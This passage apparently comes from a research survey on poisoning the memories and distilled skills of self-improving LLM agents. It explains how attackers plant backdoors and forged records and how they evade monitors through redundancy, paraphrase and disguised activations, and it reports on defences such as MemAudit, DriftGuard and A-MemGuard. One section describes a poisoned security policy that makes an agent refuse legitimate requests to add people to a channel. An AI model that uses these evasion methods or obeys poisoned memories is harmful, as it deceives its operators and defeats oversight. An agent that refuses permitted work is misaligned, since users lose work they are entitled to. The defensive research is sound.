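The absence of a precondition is more informative than its presence. If the log records every retrieval, a session without one is very unlikely to contain an attack that depends on memory. An investigator could use this to narrow down a set of suspicious sessions, though most of those left would be harmless.

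A retrieval of the planted rule does not show that the agent obeyed it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini retrieved it in all 20 of their sessions but wrote only to the legitimate recipient. Across seven models, the share of sessions with the signature had almost no correlation with the attack success rate.

### Checking who receives the email

Flagging only emails to outside addresses would have removed every false alarm in the 4,160 harmless sessions, but only because the agents wrote exclusively to colleagues. Leong therefore gave two models 200 legitimate tasks that involved writing to a client, supplier or auditor, and they completed 129 of the emails. A rule that flagged outside recipients necessarily flagged all 129. A rule that also required an earlier memory lookup flagged 58 of them, or 45%.

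The 45% applies only to legitimate external email, so a company whose agents mostly write to colleagues would have a lower overall rate. Nearly everyone the shop's agent writes to is a customer, so its overall rate would be closer to 45%.

In an earlier public version of the paper, Leong recommended the signature as a lightweight first filter, followed by a check of the recipient. Leong withdrew that recommendation after these results and now describes the signature as unsuitable as a detector on its own. One appendix still contains a recommendation for two-stage deployment, which conflicts with the main text. Leong also withdrew figures on how well the classifier worked with newer models, because they could not be reproduced from the released files.

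### What better logging would fix

An operator can make silent retrieval visible by having the framework log each note it inserts. Leong points out that OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what software does, already defines separate events for retrieval and memory operations, so the operator doesn't need a new kind of logging system.

Logging inserted memories would close the blind spot but would not make the alarm more precise. If a framework like Hermes inserts memories into every session, every session that sends an email will show a retrieval followed by a send, whether or not it is an attack. The log would be more useful if it also recorded which notes the agent received. After a harmful email, the operator could look up those notes and find other sessions that received them.

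Even then, an operator could tell from the log only that a note was present, not whether it caused the act. In 12 of 40 successful attacks where the poison was already in the agent's context, the agent looked up unrelated harmless facts before sending the email. A monitor that used only the order of calls would have linked the email to those facts. Logging retrieved content also creates a second store of sensitive data, which the operator has to protect. If the agent has already trained on the poison, there may be no retrieval to log.

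Monitors that depend on tool names can also fail when a tool is renamed. When Leong renamed the memory tool, the classifier detected none of 51 successful attacks. It detected 46 of them after a person mapped the new name to the old one.

### Monitors that also read arguments

Wagner and Soto advised designers of system-call monitors to check arguments, and some monitors for agents do so. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents an anomaly screen that learns from logs of each tool's inputs and outputs. It identifies which tools normally follow which, splits long traces into short units, and has a language model summarise the conditions under which each unit occurs. At a clinic, for example, the condition for an orthopaedic referral might be knee or arm pain. The screen flags a new trace that contains an unfamiliar unit, or a familiar one under conditions that don't fit the summary.

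The team tested TraceAegis on a simulated clinic agent and a simulated purchasing agent, with 300 abnormal traces for each. Half of the traces had calls in a new order, and the other half had a familiar order but the wrong content, such as a psychiatric referral for a patient with back pain. For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 traces with a new order, whichever of five language models it used. It caught between 64 and 130 of the 150 with a familiar order, depending on the model. The familiar-order traces are closer to what a mimicry attack would produce, and catching them depended on how well the language model judged their content.

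Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a company's vulnerability-finding agent during a simulated attack. It detected 132 of 140 altered traces, but they report no false-positive rate for this test. In their example, the attack moved a verification step to the end and replaced a normal web address with a script, which made it easy to detect for a monitor that checks order and content.

TraceAegis's learning method could make contamination hard to undo because, by design, new data can add to the learned relations between tools but cannot remove any. If a poisoned trace entered the baseline, TraceAegis would keep treating its order of calls as normal. The conditions are less vulnerable to contamination, because the language model is told to keep those that appear in most examples and drop outliers.

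*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead compares an agent's calls with written rules. A language model translates each rule into a formal constraint, such as "validate a file before using it". A solver, a program that decides whether logical constraints can all hold, then checks each call against everything the agent has done so far. It can require the agent to use the same file it validated, whereas a check of order alone would miss a switch to a different file.

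In tests on 152 runs, VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations and flagged 8 of 80 benign runs. Without access to the calls' arguments, it caught only 46 violations and flagged 13 benign runs. This is direct evidence that arguments carry information that the order of calls lacks. VIGIL's misses came from actions inside scripts, which never appear as separate tool calls. Some of its false alarms came from poorly translated rules. For example, a rule about bulk changes to a calendar became a rule about any change.

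The table compares the three methods, and its last column uses a 1% base rate for all of them. The TraceAegis figures are for the clinic agent with the language model GPT-OSS-120B.

| Method | What it reads | What it compares with | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory lookup before sending | Names and order of calls | One fixed pattern | 98% | 25–58% | 2–4% |
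| TraceAegis | Order, inputs and outputs | Learned behaviour | 97% | 8% | 11% |
| VIGIL | Order, arguments and the flow of values | Written rules | 96% | 10% | 9% |

The tests of TraceAegis and VIGIL used different tasks and kinds of harm, so the small gap between their results is weak evidence that one is better than the other. Both raised far fewer false alarms than the memory-lookup pattern, but about nine in ten of their alarms would still be false at this base rate. Neither evaluation included an adaptive attacker.

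Reading the arguments of tool calls can expose a harmful act even when the log doesn't show which memory led to it. If the forged shipping note sends a parcel to an unfamiliar address, TraceAegis could flag the address if normal shipments follow a consistent pattern, and VIGIL could block the shipment if an operator had written a rule about addresses. But Li and colleagues assume that the rules come from a trusted operator. A self-improving agent also writes its own skills. If VIGIL took its rules from a skill distilled from poisoned trajectories, the harmful behaviour would comply with those rules.

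## Can true and successful experiences poison an agent?

Stored experiences can poison an agent even when every record is accurate and every task succeeded. The harm arises only when the agent generalises from them, so they are harder to screen for than a shipment to an unfamiliar address, which a monitor can catch by reading the arguments of the tool call.

Suppose a manufacturer recalls one batch of lunchbox lids and agrees to pay for refunds without a receipt. Five customers with lids from that batch write to the shop. The agent checks the batch number and refunds all five without a receipt, and the customers are satisfied. That night, the model that distils skills reads the five trajectories and writes a rule to refund any faulty lid without asking for a receipt. The rule doesn't mention the recall. If 2% of complaints about lids concern the recalled batch, the rule is right for those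 and wrong for the other 98%. Anyone who checked the five records would find five correct refunds, and an attacker who wanted this rule would only need to send five genuine complaints.

### How a skill loses its conditions

Trajectories become skills through selection, abstraction, storage and reuse, and each step can remove something that a reader or a filter would need.

Selection determines which trajectories the skill-writing model receives. If the sample contains five recalled lids and no ordinary ones, it includes no case in which asking for a receipt was right. The model then has little evidence that the recall was the reason no receipt was needed.

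Abstraction keeps the details that recur across records and drops those that vary, such as names and order numbers. The recall appears in all five records, so a careful model would keep it, but a model looking for a short, reusable procedure may drop it as background. Like summarizing, this rewriting can also remove a phrase that a filter would have caught.

The skill is stored in a library, separate from the trajectories. If the operator deletes the five conversations, the skill remains, and without a link back to them, nobody can check what it was based on.

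When an agent reuses skills, software typically matches them to tasks by topic, so a complaint about any faulty lid can bring up the rule. How far a bad rule spreads also depends on the system. According to *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026), agents in A-Evolve load skills on demand from a catalogue, so a bad rule has no effect unless an agent loads it. Trace2Skill gives the agent its skills by default.

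### Imitating planted successes

An early attack of this kind, *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025), planted records of successes that never happened. It targeted agents that save the steps of successful tasks and imitate them on similar ones. The planted steps looked like ordinary data analysis but included an unsafe practice, such as skipping a validation check, which the record described as safe. In tests on a data-analysis agent running GPT-4o, a few planted records made up a large share of what the agent retrieved for ordinary tasks. The attack needs no trigger, because an ordinary task is enough to make the agent retrieve the records.

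Srivastava and He assumed that the agent runs code it finds in documents and that the system does not record where its memories come from, which is not true of every agent. A reviewer who knows that skipping validation is unsafe could also object to a single planted record.

Imitation can spread poison further when agents write their own tools. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted eight tools containing harmful code in a library of 232 benign ones. Coding agents used the library as a source of examples when writing new tools. Across six models and 153 programming tasks, the agents wrote and saved a new tool that reproduced the planted pattern in 20% to 42% of tasks. Nearly all the copies ran the harmful code. The attackers had wrapped the code in text that encouraged copying. Without that text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still reproduced the code in 11% of tasks, down from 42%.

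The team then removed the planted tools after the first round and, in each later round, replaced half the library with tools the agents had written. By the fifth round, Qwen3-Coder-Next was copying the harmful pattern in 68% of tasks, entirely from its own earlier tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had copied the pattern most at first, but its rate fell sharply as soon as the planted tools were gone. Its own tools were so specific that it did not retrieve them for later tasks, while Qwen kept retrieving its tools, and the harmful pattern in them, because they were general-purpose, which is also what makes a tool worth saving.

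None of the existing detectors that Wu and colleagues tried worked reliably. A code scanner's detection rate fell to 25% after a one-line rewrite, and a classifier that caught the planted tools also flagged 47% of benign ones. A fixed instruction in the operator's prompt that discouraged this kind of copying cut its rate to 6.7% or less, though the team describes the instruction as a soft control that depends on the model. The set-up favoured the attack because agents had to write a tool for each task and could not call an existing one.

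### Harmful steps that become skills

Distillation can also make a harmful record harder to recognise. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave two skill-writing systems 65 records in which an agent did something harmful, such as sending data outside. Each record had a description that suited routine work. A language-model judge flagged 98.5% of the raw records but only 11.4% of the 264 skills that one of the systems, SkillX, wrote from them.

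That drop probably overstates the effect. SkillX generated about four skills per record, and some may have been harmless fragments that the judge correctly passed. The other system, Anything2Skill, generated roughly one skill for each record it used, and the judge's detection rate fell from 100% to 44%. Harmless-sounding names accounted for some of the missed detections. In a sample of SkillX's skills, the judge flagged 37% when given only their content but 10% when also given their names and descriptions.

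Deleting the source records did not solve the problem. In 25 test tasks, the agent's software chose a harmful-looking skill 10 times before the deletion and 8 times afterwards. The skills had not changed, so the small difference may be chance.

Ying and colleagues used the same model to write the skills, choose among them and judge them. They counted an attack as successful if their detectors flagged the chosen skill as harmful, and they did not run the skills on live services. In their main test, the agent chose such a skill for 56% of the targeted tasks, but 305 of the library's 356 skills came from poisoned records, far more than an ordinary library would contain.

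Their defence tests were smaller still, with only 15 tasks. Reviewing skills before storage left one harmful selection, blocking risky actions at run time left none, and using both left two. According to the team, the review removed some skills, so the software picked others whose actions the monitor's fixed patterns did not cover. With so few tasks, chance could also explain the result. The case for screening the raw record before a model rewrites it is clearer, since the judge caught nearly everything at that point. An adaptive attacker would then write records to pass that judge, which this attack was not designed to do.

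A stray step enters a skill only if the skill-writing system admits the record, attributes the outcome to the step, and keeps the step through rewriting. Chen and colleagues took completed spreadsheet tasks and added a harmful step that appeared to explain why each task had succeeded. With three such records in a batch of 30, the system SkillClaw wrote the step into its skill in 91% of 600 trials. The rate ranged from 70% to 100% across six models.

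The attack's success depended mostly on repetition and apparent usefulness. It succeeded in 5 of 25 trials with one poisoned record, 21 of 25 with two and all 25 with three. When the step appeared in the record without seeming to cause the success, it entered the skill in 8 of 25 trials. Repetition helps the attacker because it makes a step look more worth learning and, if the screen updates its baseline from recent sessions, more normal.

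The experiments examined only the text of the skills, not what an agent would do with them, and SkillClaw's optional quality checks were switched off. Results also vary between laboratories. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 62% of 600 trials on Trace2Skill by presenting the harmful step as the missing fix for a failed task. In *SkillPoison*, by Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), Trace2Skill rejected the same attack all nine times. The two teams used different models and tasks, so neither figure is a good guide to other systems.

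An attacker may not need to write the records. In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, Luo, Wang and Shu (2026) studied an attacker who can only submit tasks. The attacker's requests led the agent to perform an extra action whenever a certain cue was present, and to state that rule in its own log. A trusted system then distilled the logs into a skill. On new tasks with the cue, the agent both solved the task and performed the extra action 46% of the time with one skill-writing system and 51% with another, compared with 52% when the rule was written directly into the skill. The agent solved only about half of these tasks in any case, so when it succeeded, it nearly always performed the extra action.

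The attack worked on more capable models, with a success rate of about 70% on both systems with GPT-5.5. The backdoor persisted through five rounds of harmless updates. With versions of two open models that had built-in safeguards, the success rate fell from 54% to 43% for the smaller model but rose from 48% to 52% for the larger. The extra actions were harmless stand-ins, such as adding an identifier to an answer. Every log came from a trusted agent that had done real work, but the requests contained demonstrations of a rule that no ordinary customer would include, so an anomaly screen might be able to detect them.

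### Correct cases, wrong lessons

Other attacks start from actions that really were correct. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, gave agents unusual problems together with methods that solved them. Each method had to meet two conditions:

the method solves the unusual case

average success of the method on ordinary tasks < ε

where ε is a small number. An agent that learned only from the first condition would have no reason to reject the case. Each case also warned of a disaster if anyone used a different method. The agents reflected on these cases and turned them into high-priority rules. The table shows their accuracy on ordinary tasks with clean memories and then with poisoned ones.

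| Agent | Mathematics | Medicine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic agent | 91% → 40% | 87% → 43% | 98% → 87% |
| GPT-4o, LangChain | 93% → 39% | 86% → 45% | 99% → 88% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 99% → 29% | 93% → 69% | 100% → 96% |

In all nine tests, the poisoned agent did worse than the same agent with no memory. In tool use, the attack mainly made the agent waste effort, raising the average number of steps from 1.2–1.3 to about 3. Wang and colleagues also report that their attack outperformed earlier ones when a language model audited the memories. But the cases were not wholly true experiences, because nobody had observed the disasters they warned of.

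Zhang and colleagues tested a case closer to the shop's five refunds. Their attacker chose 15 records from a pool of verified successes and could not change any action, output or result. In one example, the records came from table-processing programs, each of which correctly renumbered a table's rows because its task required it. The resulting skill was to renumber rows after any filtering, grouping or selection. On a later task that required the original row numbers, the agent followed the skill and got the wrong answer, although it had solved the same task without the attack.

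The team counted an attack as successful only if the agent had originally solved the task, now failed it, and showed signs of the targeted habit. Success rates ranged from 18% to 96% in the main tests, which covered three kinds of task and two skill-writing systems. However, the attacker could also attach notes to the records, crediting the habit with the success and describing what would have gone wrong without it. Another part of the attack arranged the records so that the habit appeared to help across many kinds of task. The table shows accuracy with the system AutoSkill, including versions of the attack that lacked one of these parts.

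| Task | No attack | Full attack | Without the notes | Without the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies another | 94% | 24% | 96% | 96% |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 80% | 58% | 90% | 89% |
| Writing data-processing code | 54% | 44% | 45% | 48% |

On both sentence tasks, true records without the notes did no damage. On the coding task, accuracy with these records was still about eight points lower than with no attack (45.2% versus 53.6%), so true records alone may be able to mislead an agent. This is slim evidence for the hardest case, especially since the skill-writing model received only the attacker's 15 records.

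On the sentence-implication task, removing the part of the notes about what would have gone wrong cut the attack success rate from 74% to 1% with AutoSkill, and from 71% to 34% with Trace2Skill. These warnings resemble the warnings of disaster in *OEP*. In both attacks, the persuasive part is a claim about something that did not happen, so it cannot be checked against a log of what did happen. An operator could reject commentary from strangers and keep only actions and outcomes. But a customer can put a warning in an ordinary message, so the operator would also have to keep such messages away from the skill-writing model.

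The poison seems to have passed the learning system's own checks because the habit it promoted was valid. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack by Chen and colleagues to promote the same habit, it succeeded 94% of the time on one sentence task with Trace2Skill, which had rejected all nine earlier attempts. An adapted version of the *OEP* attack never succeeded more than 21% of the time, so success with one form of memory does not guarantee success with another.

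These figures are not estimates of how often a working agent would fail. The sentence tasks require a single judgement, not a sequence of actions, and the sentence-implication test used only items where the targeted shortcut gives the wrong answer. In the shop example, the equivalent would be testing the refund rule only on lids outside the recall.

### When a defence learns too much from a real attack

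A defence that learns from experience can make the same mistake. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) studied SED, a system that reviews an agent's trajectories and writes a security policy after each one it judges harmful. They let one real attack succeed in a simulated workplace chat, where hidden instructions in a piece of content made the agent add an outsider to a private channel. SED correctly judged this harmful.

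The attack tended to make SED write policies that treated membership changes themselves as unsafe, when the right lesson was to refuse only changes prompted by untrusted content. The agent then completed only 18 of 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people, compared with all 50 when SED had learned from a different attack but not this one. It still completed every unrelated task and resisted the original attack in all 60 trials. In a second batch of ten runs, it completed 52% of the legitimate requests.

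This is the clearest case of poisoning through a true record, because the attack really happened and the judge was right about it. A filter that discarded the record would also discard what SED is meant to learn. Cruder attacks on SED failed; for example, false reports of harm never fooled its judge in ten attempts. SED also wrote overly strict policies with no attacker involved, after its judge mistook legitimate but sensitive work for an attack. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

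They tried two remedies on the second batch. Showing the policy-writing model a similar legitimate request raised completion from 52% to 82%, and testing each new policy on legitimate requests before adopting it raised completion to 88%. With another agent model, the example helped more than the test, raising completion from 44% to 72%, compared with 60% for the test. Some failures remained even when the policy contained the right exception, because the agent applied it too cautiously.

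The study covers one defence and five kinds of legitimate request, and the attack works only on agents that obey the hidden instruction. Three newer models did not obey it, so SED had nothing to learn from. Noor and Jiang cite a similar but milder result for another defence, Membrane. Poisoning 20% of Membrane's memory raised its false refusal rate from 10.8% to 15.4% but barely changed the attack success rate.

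### Whether such poison is still "in-distribution"

Most of these attacks leave something objectionable in a single record. *MemoryGraft*, *EVOMAL*, *SkillJack* and the attack by Chen and colleagues all store a harmful action or harmful code, which learning then spreads or disguises. A better screener could in principle reject each of these records. In *OEP* and *SkillPoison*, the actions are correct, and the attacker exploits the learning rule with the help of misleading commentary, which the attack on SED does not need.

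An attacker's complaint about a recalled lid meets only half of the definition of in-distribution poison. It has the same features as an honest one, so no screen could separate them, but it is not harmful in itself. A model whose rule included the recall as a condition would learn something useful from it. The harm depends on both the record and how the model learns from it, so even a perfect screen for harmful records would let it through.

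The sample may still be unusual even if each experience in it is ordinary. If 2% of lid complaints concern the recall, a random batch of 30 would contain fewer than one recall complaint on average, and five or more would turn up by chance in only about one in 3,300 batches. A screen that checked the make-up of each batch would flag such a surge. But a real recall would produce the same surge, and the skill-writing model could draw the same wrong rule from it with no attacker involved. The operator needs to prevent that rule in either case, so knowing whether an attacker caused the surge would not be enough.

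The signal would also fade once the agent adopted the rule, because refunds without receipts would become common and enter the baseline. Chen and colleagues warn that such trajectories could look like independent support for the skill that produced them, but did not test this. The mistake is easiest to see before adoption, by comparing the rule with its evidence. All five refunds depended on a recall, but the rule applies to every lid.

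## Which detectors still work when the attacker knows them?

If the shop compares each new refund rule with its evidence, an attacker who expects this check will try to supply evidence that fits the rule better. Attackers will try to adapt to any other detector too, so a detector's value depends on what they must give up to avoid it.

Suppose a detector gives each item x a suspicion score s(x) and flags it if the score reaches a threshold τ. The attacker can reword, split, pad or repeat the poison, provided that it still works often enough. If e is the lowest attack success rate the attacker would accept, the best disguise has the score

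s\* = the lowest s(x) among all x with an attack success rate of at least e

A signal still works against an attacker who knows about it if s\* ≥ τ, because the attacker then can't get below the threshold without losing the attack's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rewording a note lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.3, which is below the threshold. If the attack success rate falls only from 80% to 78%, the signal has failed. If it falls to 5%, the signal has worked, even though the detector no longer flags the note.

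*MEMSAD*'s closeness score partly meets this standard, because an attacker who lowers an entry's score also lowers its retrieval rank. But if the entry only needs to rank in the top five, the attacker can often lower the score and still keep it there.

### What a fair test requires

In 2002, Wagner and Soto recommended that every paper proposing a new intrusion detector analyse in detail how attackers might evade it. They also asked designers to publish their full implementations so that others could analyse them. They acknowledged that they hadn't measured how much effort or knowledge their own attack required.

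In a fair test, the attacker knows the detector's design and can optimise against it, and the evaluators confirm that the disguised attack still works. They also report the false-positive rate on benign examples, which should include rare and influential experience because a detector is most likely to mistake it for poison. They should also report how many queries, planted entries and accounts the attacker needed to evade detection, and how much weaker the attack became as a result.

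Many published evaluations still don't meet this standard. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A detector that withstands a weak attack may also fail against a stronger one, as node-level intrusion detectors did against Contorter. Nobody has yet adapted an attack of that kind to MirGuard.

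*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a result can change when the attacker knows the defence. The researchers planted forged records in which an agent appeared to have completed a safety check, so that it would skip the check later. Their defence, SENTINEL, relies mainly on five signs of forgery, including stock phrases, implausible claims of perfect success, and references to more past cases than the memory contains. It rejects only records that show at least three of the five.

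On a medical-records agent, SENTINEL cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero with each of three language models and raised no false alarms on 326 benign records. But the team had taken SENTINEL's list of stock phrases from its own attack templates. In a preliminary test, SENTINEL's five checks gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew the patterns and paraphrased the records, changing only wording that the attack didn't need.

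The perfect scores are also uncertain because the samples are small. With no successes in 50 trials per model, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 7%. The true false-positive rate could be about 1.2% despite no false alarms on 326 records, which would mean about 1,200 false alarms in a store of 100,000 benign entries.

### Rerunning a decision without one memory

An attacker can reword a poisoned memory entry, but the attack works only if the entry influences the agent. A causal test measures an entry's influence by removing it, rerunning the decision and comparing the outcomes.

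Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, use this test after an agent has done something harmful. Their program takes the entries that the agent had retrieved, removes one at a time and reruns the agent. Each entry's influence is

h(original output) − h(output without the entry)

where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. The program adds up these scores over all the harmful events. It also gives each entry a structural score, which rises if the entry contradicts similar entries in the store. It then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.6 on influence and 0.4 on structure, and deletes the highest-ranked entries. It waits until it has examined every event, so that an early deletion can't distort later results.

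The team tested MemAudit on MINJA attacks against a question-answering agent and a shopping agent, each with three language models. Poison made up 20% of the first agent's memory and 15% of the second's. Before the audit, the attacks succeeded 50% to 83% of the time. Afterwards, the success rate was zero in five of the six tests and 10% in the other, although another table in the paper lists zero for that test. Deleting the same number of entries at random or by two simpler rules left the rate between 49% and 87%.

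Neither score worked well alone. Attacks still succeeded 28% to 48% of the time when the detector used only influence, and 32% to 50% of the time when it used only structure. The results also depended on the weighting. When the team changed the weight on influence to 0.4 or 0.8, the attack success rate was between 19% and 40%. An operator facing an unfamiliar attack would not know which weight to choose.

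MemAudit stopped working when the memory contained more poison. When 25% of the memory was poisoned, attacks on the question-answering agent succeeded 40% to 70% of the time after the audit. At 24%, attacks on the shopping agent succeeded 80% to 87% of the time, so the audit had no effect. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the poisoned entries reinforcing one another.

Two entries are enough to show the problem. Suppose the shop's agent retrieves two forged notes, A and B, and either one is enough to make it send a parcel to the wrong address. Then

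influence of A = h(A and B) − h(B alone) = 1 − 1 = 0

and the influence of B is also 0. Removing both notes would prevent the harm, but removing either one changes nothing. The attacker has defeated the test by planting a spare copy, without weakening the attack.

An auditor could remove entries in pairs, but then the attacker could plant three copies. Testing every combination of five retrieved entries takes 31 reruns, and testing every combination of 20 takes more than a million. The auditor could instead test each entry alone in an otherwise empty memory. This would expose A and B, because each does harm alone, but it would miss harm that requires two different notes together. If the attacker planted two copies of each of those notes, both tests of single entries would fail, because removing any one of the four would leave a harmful pair in place and any one alone would do no harm.

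If the store records sources, removing all the entries from one source at once would take less work. Spare copies would then help only an attacker who had planted them through several sources.

Redundancy forces the attacker to plant more entries. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the audit did not fail until poison made up about a quarter of the store. In a large store that covers many subjects, the attacker would probably need a much smaller share, because the poisoned entries only have to outnumber the benign ones that the agent might retrieve for the same request.

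A causal test can also flag an accurate entry. Suppose an accurate note says that customers with faulty lids get free replacements. Without that note, the agent might send no parcel at all, so none would go to the attacker. The accurate note and a forged shipping note could therefore both have an influence of 1. The structural score might not separate them, since an accurate note about a new policy can contradict older notes. Tan and colleagues report results only for attacked tasks, which don't show how much useful experience the audit deleted.

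MemAudit can find a poisoned note that looks normal, but only if someone recognises the harmful outcome and has a way to rerun the events that led to it. It therefore misses attacks that nobody notices, much as audits of trained models can miss a backdoor when nobody uses its trigger. Tan and colleagues did not test MemAudit against an attacker who knew about it.

### Predicting the result of a rerun

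Rerunning a task for every retrieved entry takes too long while a customer is waiting. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does the reruns in advance and trains a model to predict their results.

To collect training data, they pause an agent just before an action. A language model rewrites one of the retrieved memories to remove any suspected harmful instruction but keep the useful content. The agent then continues from the same point, once with each version of the memory. They record whether the rewrite changed the next action, stopped an attack, stopped a policy violation, or turned a failed task into a successful one. They repeat each comparison three times and use the majority result for each label.

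A 7-billion-parameter model learns to predict the labels from the task, its history so far and the retrieved memories. In deployment, DriftGuard flags a memory if any of the four predicted probabilities reaches a threshold, and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the flagged memory before the agent reads it.

At a false-positive rate of 10%, DriftGuard caught 48% to 73% of the memories that the reruns had labelled as harmful influences, depending on the benchmark and the agent. Claude Opus 5, the best of the language models that the team asked to rank the same memories, caught 33% to 56%. In one test on MPBench, about 4% of the retrieved memories had this label and DriftGuard caught 55% of them, so only about 19% of the memories it flagged would be harmful influences.

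False alarms do less damage when the operator rewrites memories instead of deleting them. Across nine combinations of attack and benchmark, DriftGuard reduced attack success rates from 20–77% to 3–6%, and the agents completed more of their tasks in all nine. But task success collapsed when the threshold was so low that DriftGuard rewrote nearly every memory. With normal thresholds, DriftGuard added about 1.5 seconds per task, mostly for rewriting. Direct reruns were about 20 times slower.

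An attacker who has planted a single note can't hide its effect from a real rerun without making the attack fail. If a model predicts the result instead, the attacker may be able to find wording that the model rates as harmless but the agent still obeys. Pan and colleagues tested three existing attacks, none of them designed to fool DriftGuard. In the detection tests, the training and test data came from the same benchmarks, so the model had already learned from similar attacks. Redundant notes also remain a problem because the training changed only one memory at a time, which the team acknowledges misses interactions between memories.

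Whether an honest but influential note is labelled harmful depends on the rewriting step. A change in the agent's next action counts as a sign of harm even if the change is neutral. An honest note avoids this label if the language model flags nothing as suspicious and leaves the note essentially unchanged. But the model could also leave a forged shipping rule unchanged because it reads like an ordinary one. The comparison would then show no effect, or the team would exclude the rule from the training data. DriftGuard can therefore have the same difficulty recognising in-distribution poison as the model that prepares its training examples.

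### Comparing what several memories suggest

Two memories can look equally normal but lead to different actions. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses such disagreements to detect poisoned memories. For each request, the agent retrieves several memories, usually four, and reasons from each one separately. A language model works out the consensus and rejects memories whose reasoning is inconsistent with it. A-MemGuard also saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson" and makes the agent reconsider later plans that resemble it.

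The A-MemGuard paper reports that its defence reduces attack success by over 95%, but most of its results for completed tasks are weaker. For AgentPoison attacks on a medical-records agent, the attack success rate at retrieval fell from 100% to about 2% or less, while the rate for completed tasks fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%. On a question-answering agent, the rate for completed tasks fell from 28–54% to 18–43%. The MINJA attack's success rate fell from about 67% to 23–26%. On ordinary medical-records tasks, accuracy fell by as much as 12 percentage points in one configuration and rose slightly in another. The defence also more than doubled token use.

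Wei and colleagues tried two simpler versions that worked more like conventional anomaly screens. One flagged reasoning whose embedding was far from the average, and the attack still succeeded 72% to 100% of the time at every threshold. The other flagged reasoning that fell outside any dense cluster. Its best setting cut the attack success rate to 19%, but accuracy on ordinary tasks was only 42%, compared with 64% for the main version.

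Consensus protects the agent only if most of the memories being compared are benign. Wei and colleagues assume that most of the memory store is benign, but each comparison includes only the memories retrieved for one request. If the agent retrieves four, the attacker needs only three poisoned memories that rank high enough to be retrieved, even if the store holds a million benign ones. If it retrieves eight, the attacker needs five. In one set of tests, retrieving eight memories instead of two reduced the attack success rate from 42% to 4%, but the attacker did not respond by planting more poisoned memories.

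Karamchandani and colleagues designed their forged records to defeat this kind of consensus. They planted more than a dozen, and the later ones cited the earlier ones as precedent. On the medical-records agent, the attack succeeded in all 50 trials with each of three language models, whether A-MemGuard used simple rules or a language-model judge. With simple rules, A-MemGuard reduced the attack success rate only from 52% to 46% on a question-answering agent and from 48% to 38% on a shopping agent.

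This is one of the few tests in which an attacker targeted a known memory defence. But the attacker could write directly to the memory and label the forged records as the agent's own work. An outsider who can only influence what the agent reads would find it harder to build a majority.

Consensus also requires at least two memories. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory formation, uses an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips the check when there is only one record. If an attacker planted the first note about a new product, the agent would have no other note to compare it with.

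Like other consistency checks, A-MemGuard may reject a genuine change of address, and it could then save the correct reasoning as a mistake to avoid. Wei and colleagues' accuracy figures for ordinary tasks do not show how often this would happen, because they do not separate out cases where the facts had changed.

An attacker who builds a majority may leave other evidence. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks are visible in metadata (information about the entries, not their content), which they check across whole batches. Chen and colleagues tried a similar check on skills, requiring support from several users and several groups of sessions and penalising sessions with very similar text. It blocked all 25 poisoned skills whose support came from a single group and accepted the one honest skill they tested. An attacker who knew about the check would need more accounts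 and more varied sessions, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated fake users might pass.

### Signals inside the model

An attacker can choose the words of a skill but has less direct control over how a model processes them. *RouteGuard* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines a model's internal activity as it reads an untrusted skill, before an agent uses it. The paper argues that filtering the text works poorly because honest skills also consist of instructions. A harmful instruction may stand out on a web page but blend into a skill.

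Their main signal is attention, the set of weights that determines how much a model draws on each part of its input when it produces a word. RouteGuard divides the skill into chunks and adds a few fixed prompts, including one about whether to use the skill. It then measures how much attention the response gives to each chunk. For each layer of the network, it calculates

concentration = z(U) + z(M) − z(E)

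U is the largest amount of attention on any chunk, M is its lead over the second-largest amount, and E is the entropy, which is high when attention is spread evenly. The function z expresses each quantity in standard deviations from its mean. RouteGuard combines this score with a second detector, which checks the model's intermediate calculations for signs that the model is shifting toward a harmful goal.

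On a set of subtly poisoned skills, RouteGuard had an F1 score of 0.88. It caught 90.5% of the skill-description attacks that a word-based scan had missed. Larger shifts in attention were associated with more harmful outputs, so an attacker who reduces this signal may also weaken the attack. But a correlation among existing attacks does not rule out a new attack that does as much harm with a weaker signal.

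If a skill has five chunks, and a harmful chunk receives 60% of the attention while the others receive 10% each, the concentration score would be high. If the attacker spread the harmful instruction over three chunks, each of the five might receive 20%. Attention would then be even, although the three harmful chunks would still receive 60% of it in total. The attack might become less effective, or RouteGuard's second detector might catch it. The paper's five evaluation questions do not cover an attacker who optimises against these signals.

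Similar monitors have failed against attackers who know about them. In 2024, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that an attacker can disguise a model's internal activity. Classifiers trained to recognise harmful requests from that activity often went from catching all of them to catching none, while the attack still succeeded 90% of the time. On a harder task, writing database queries, the disguise made the model perform worse. Monitoring internal activity may therefore be more useful against attacks that require the model to do complex work.

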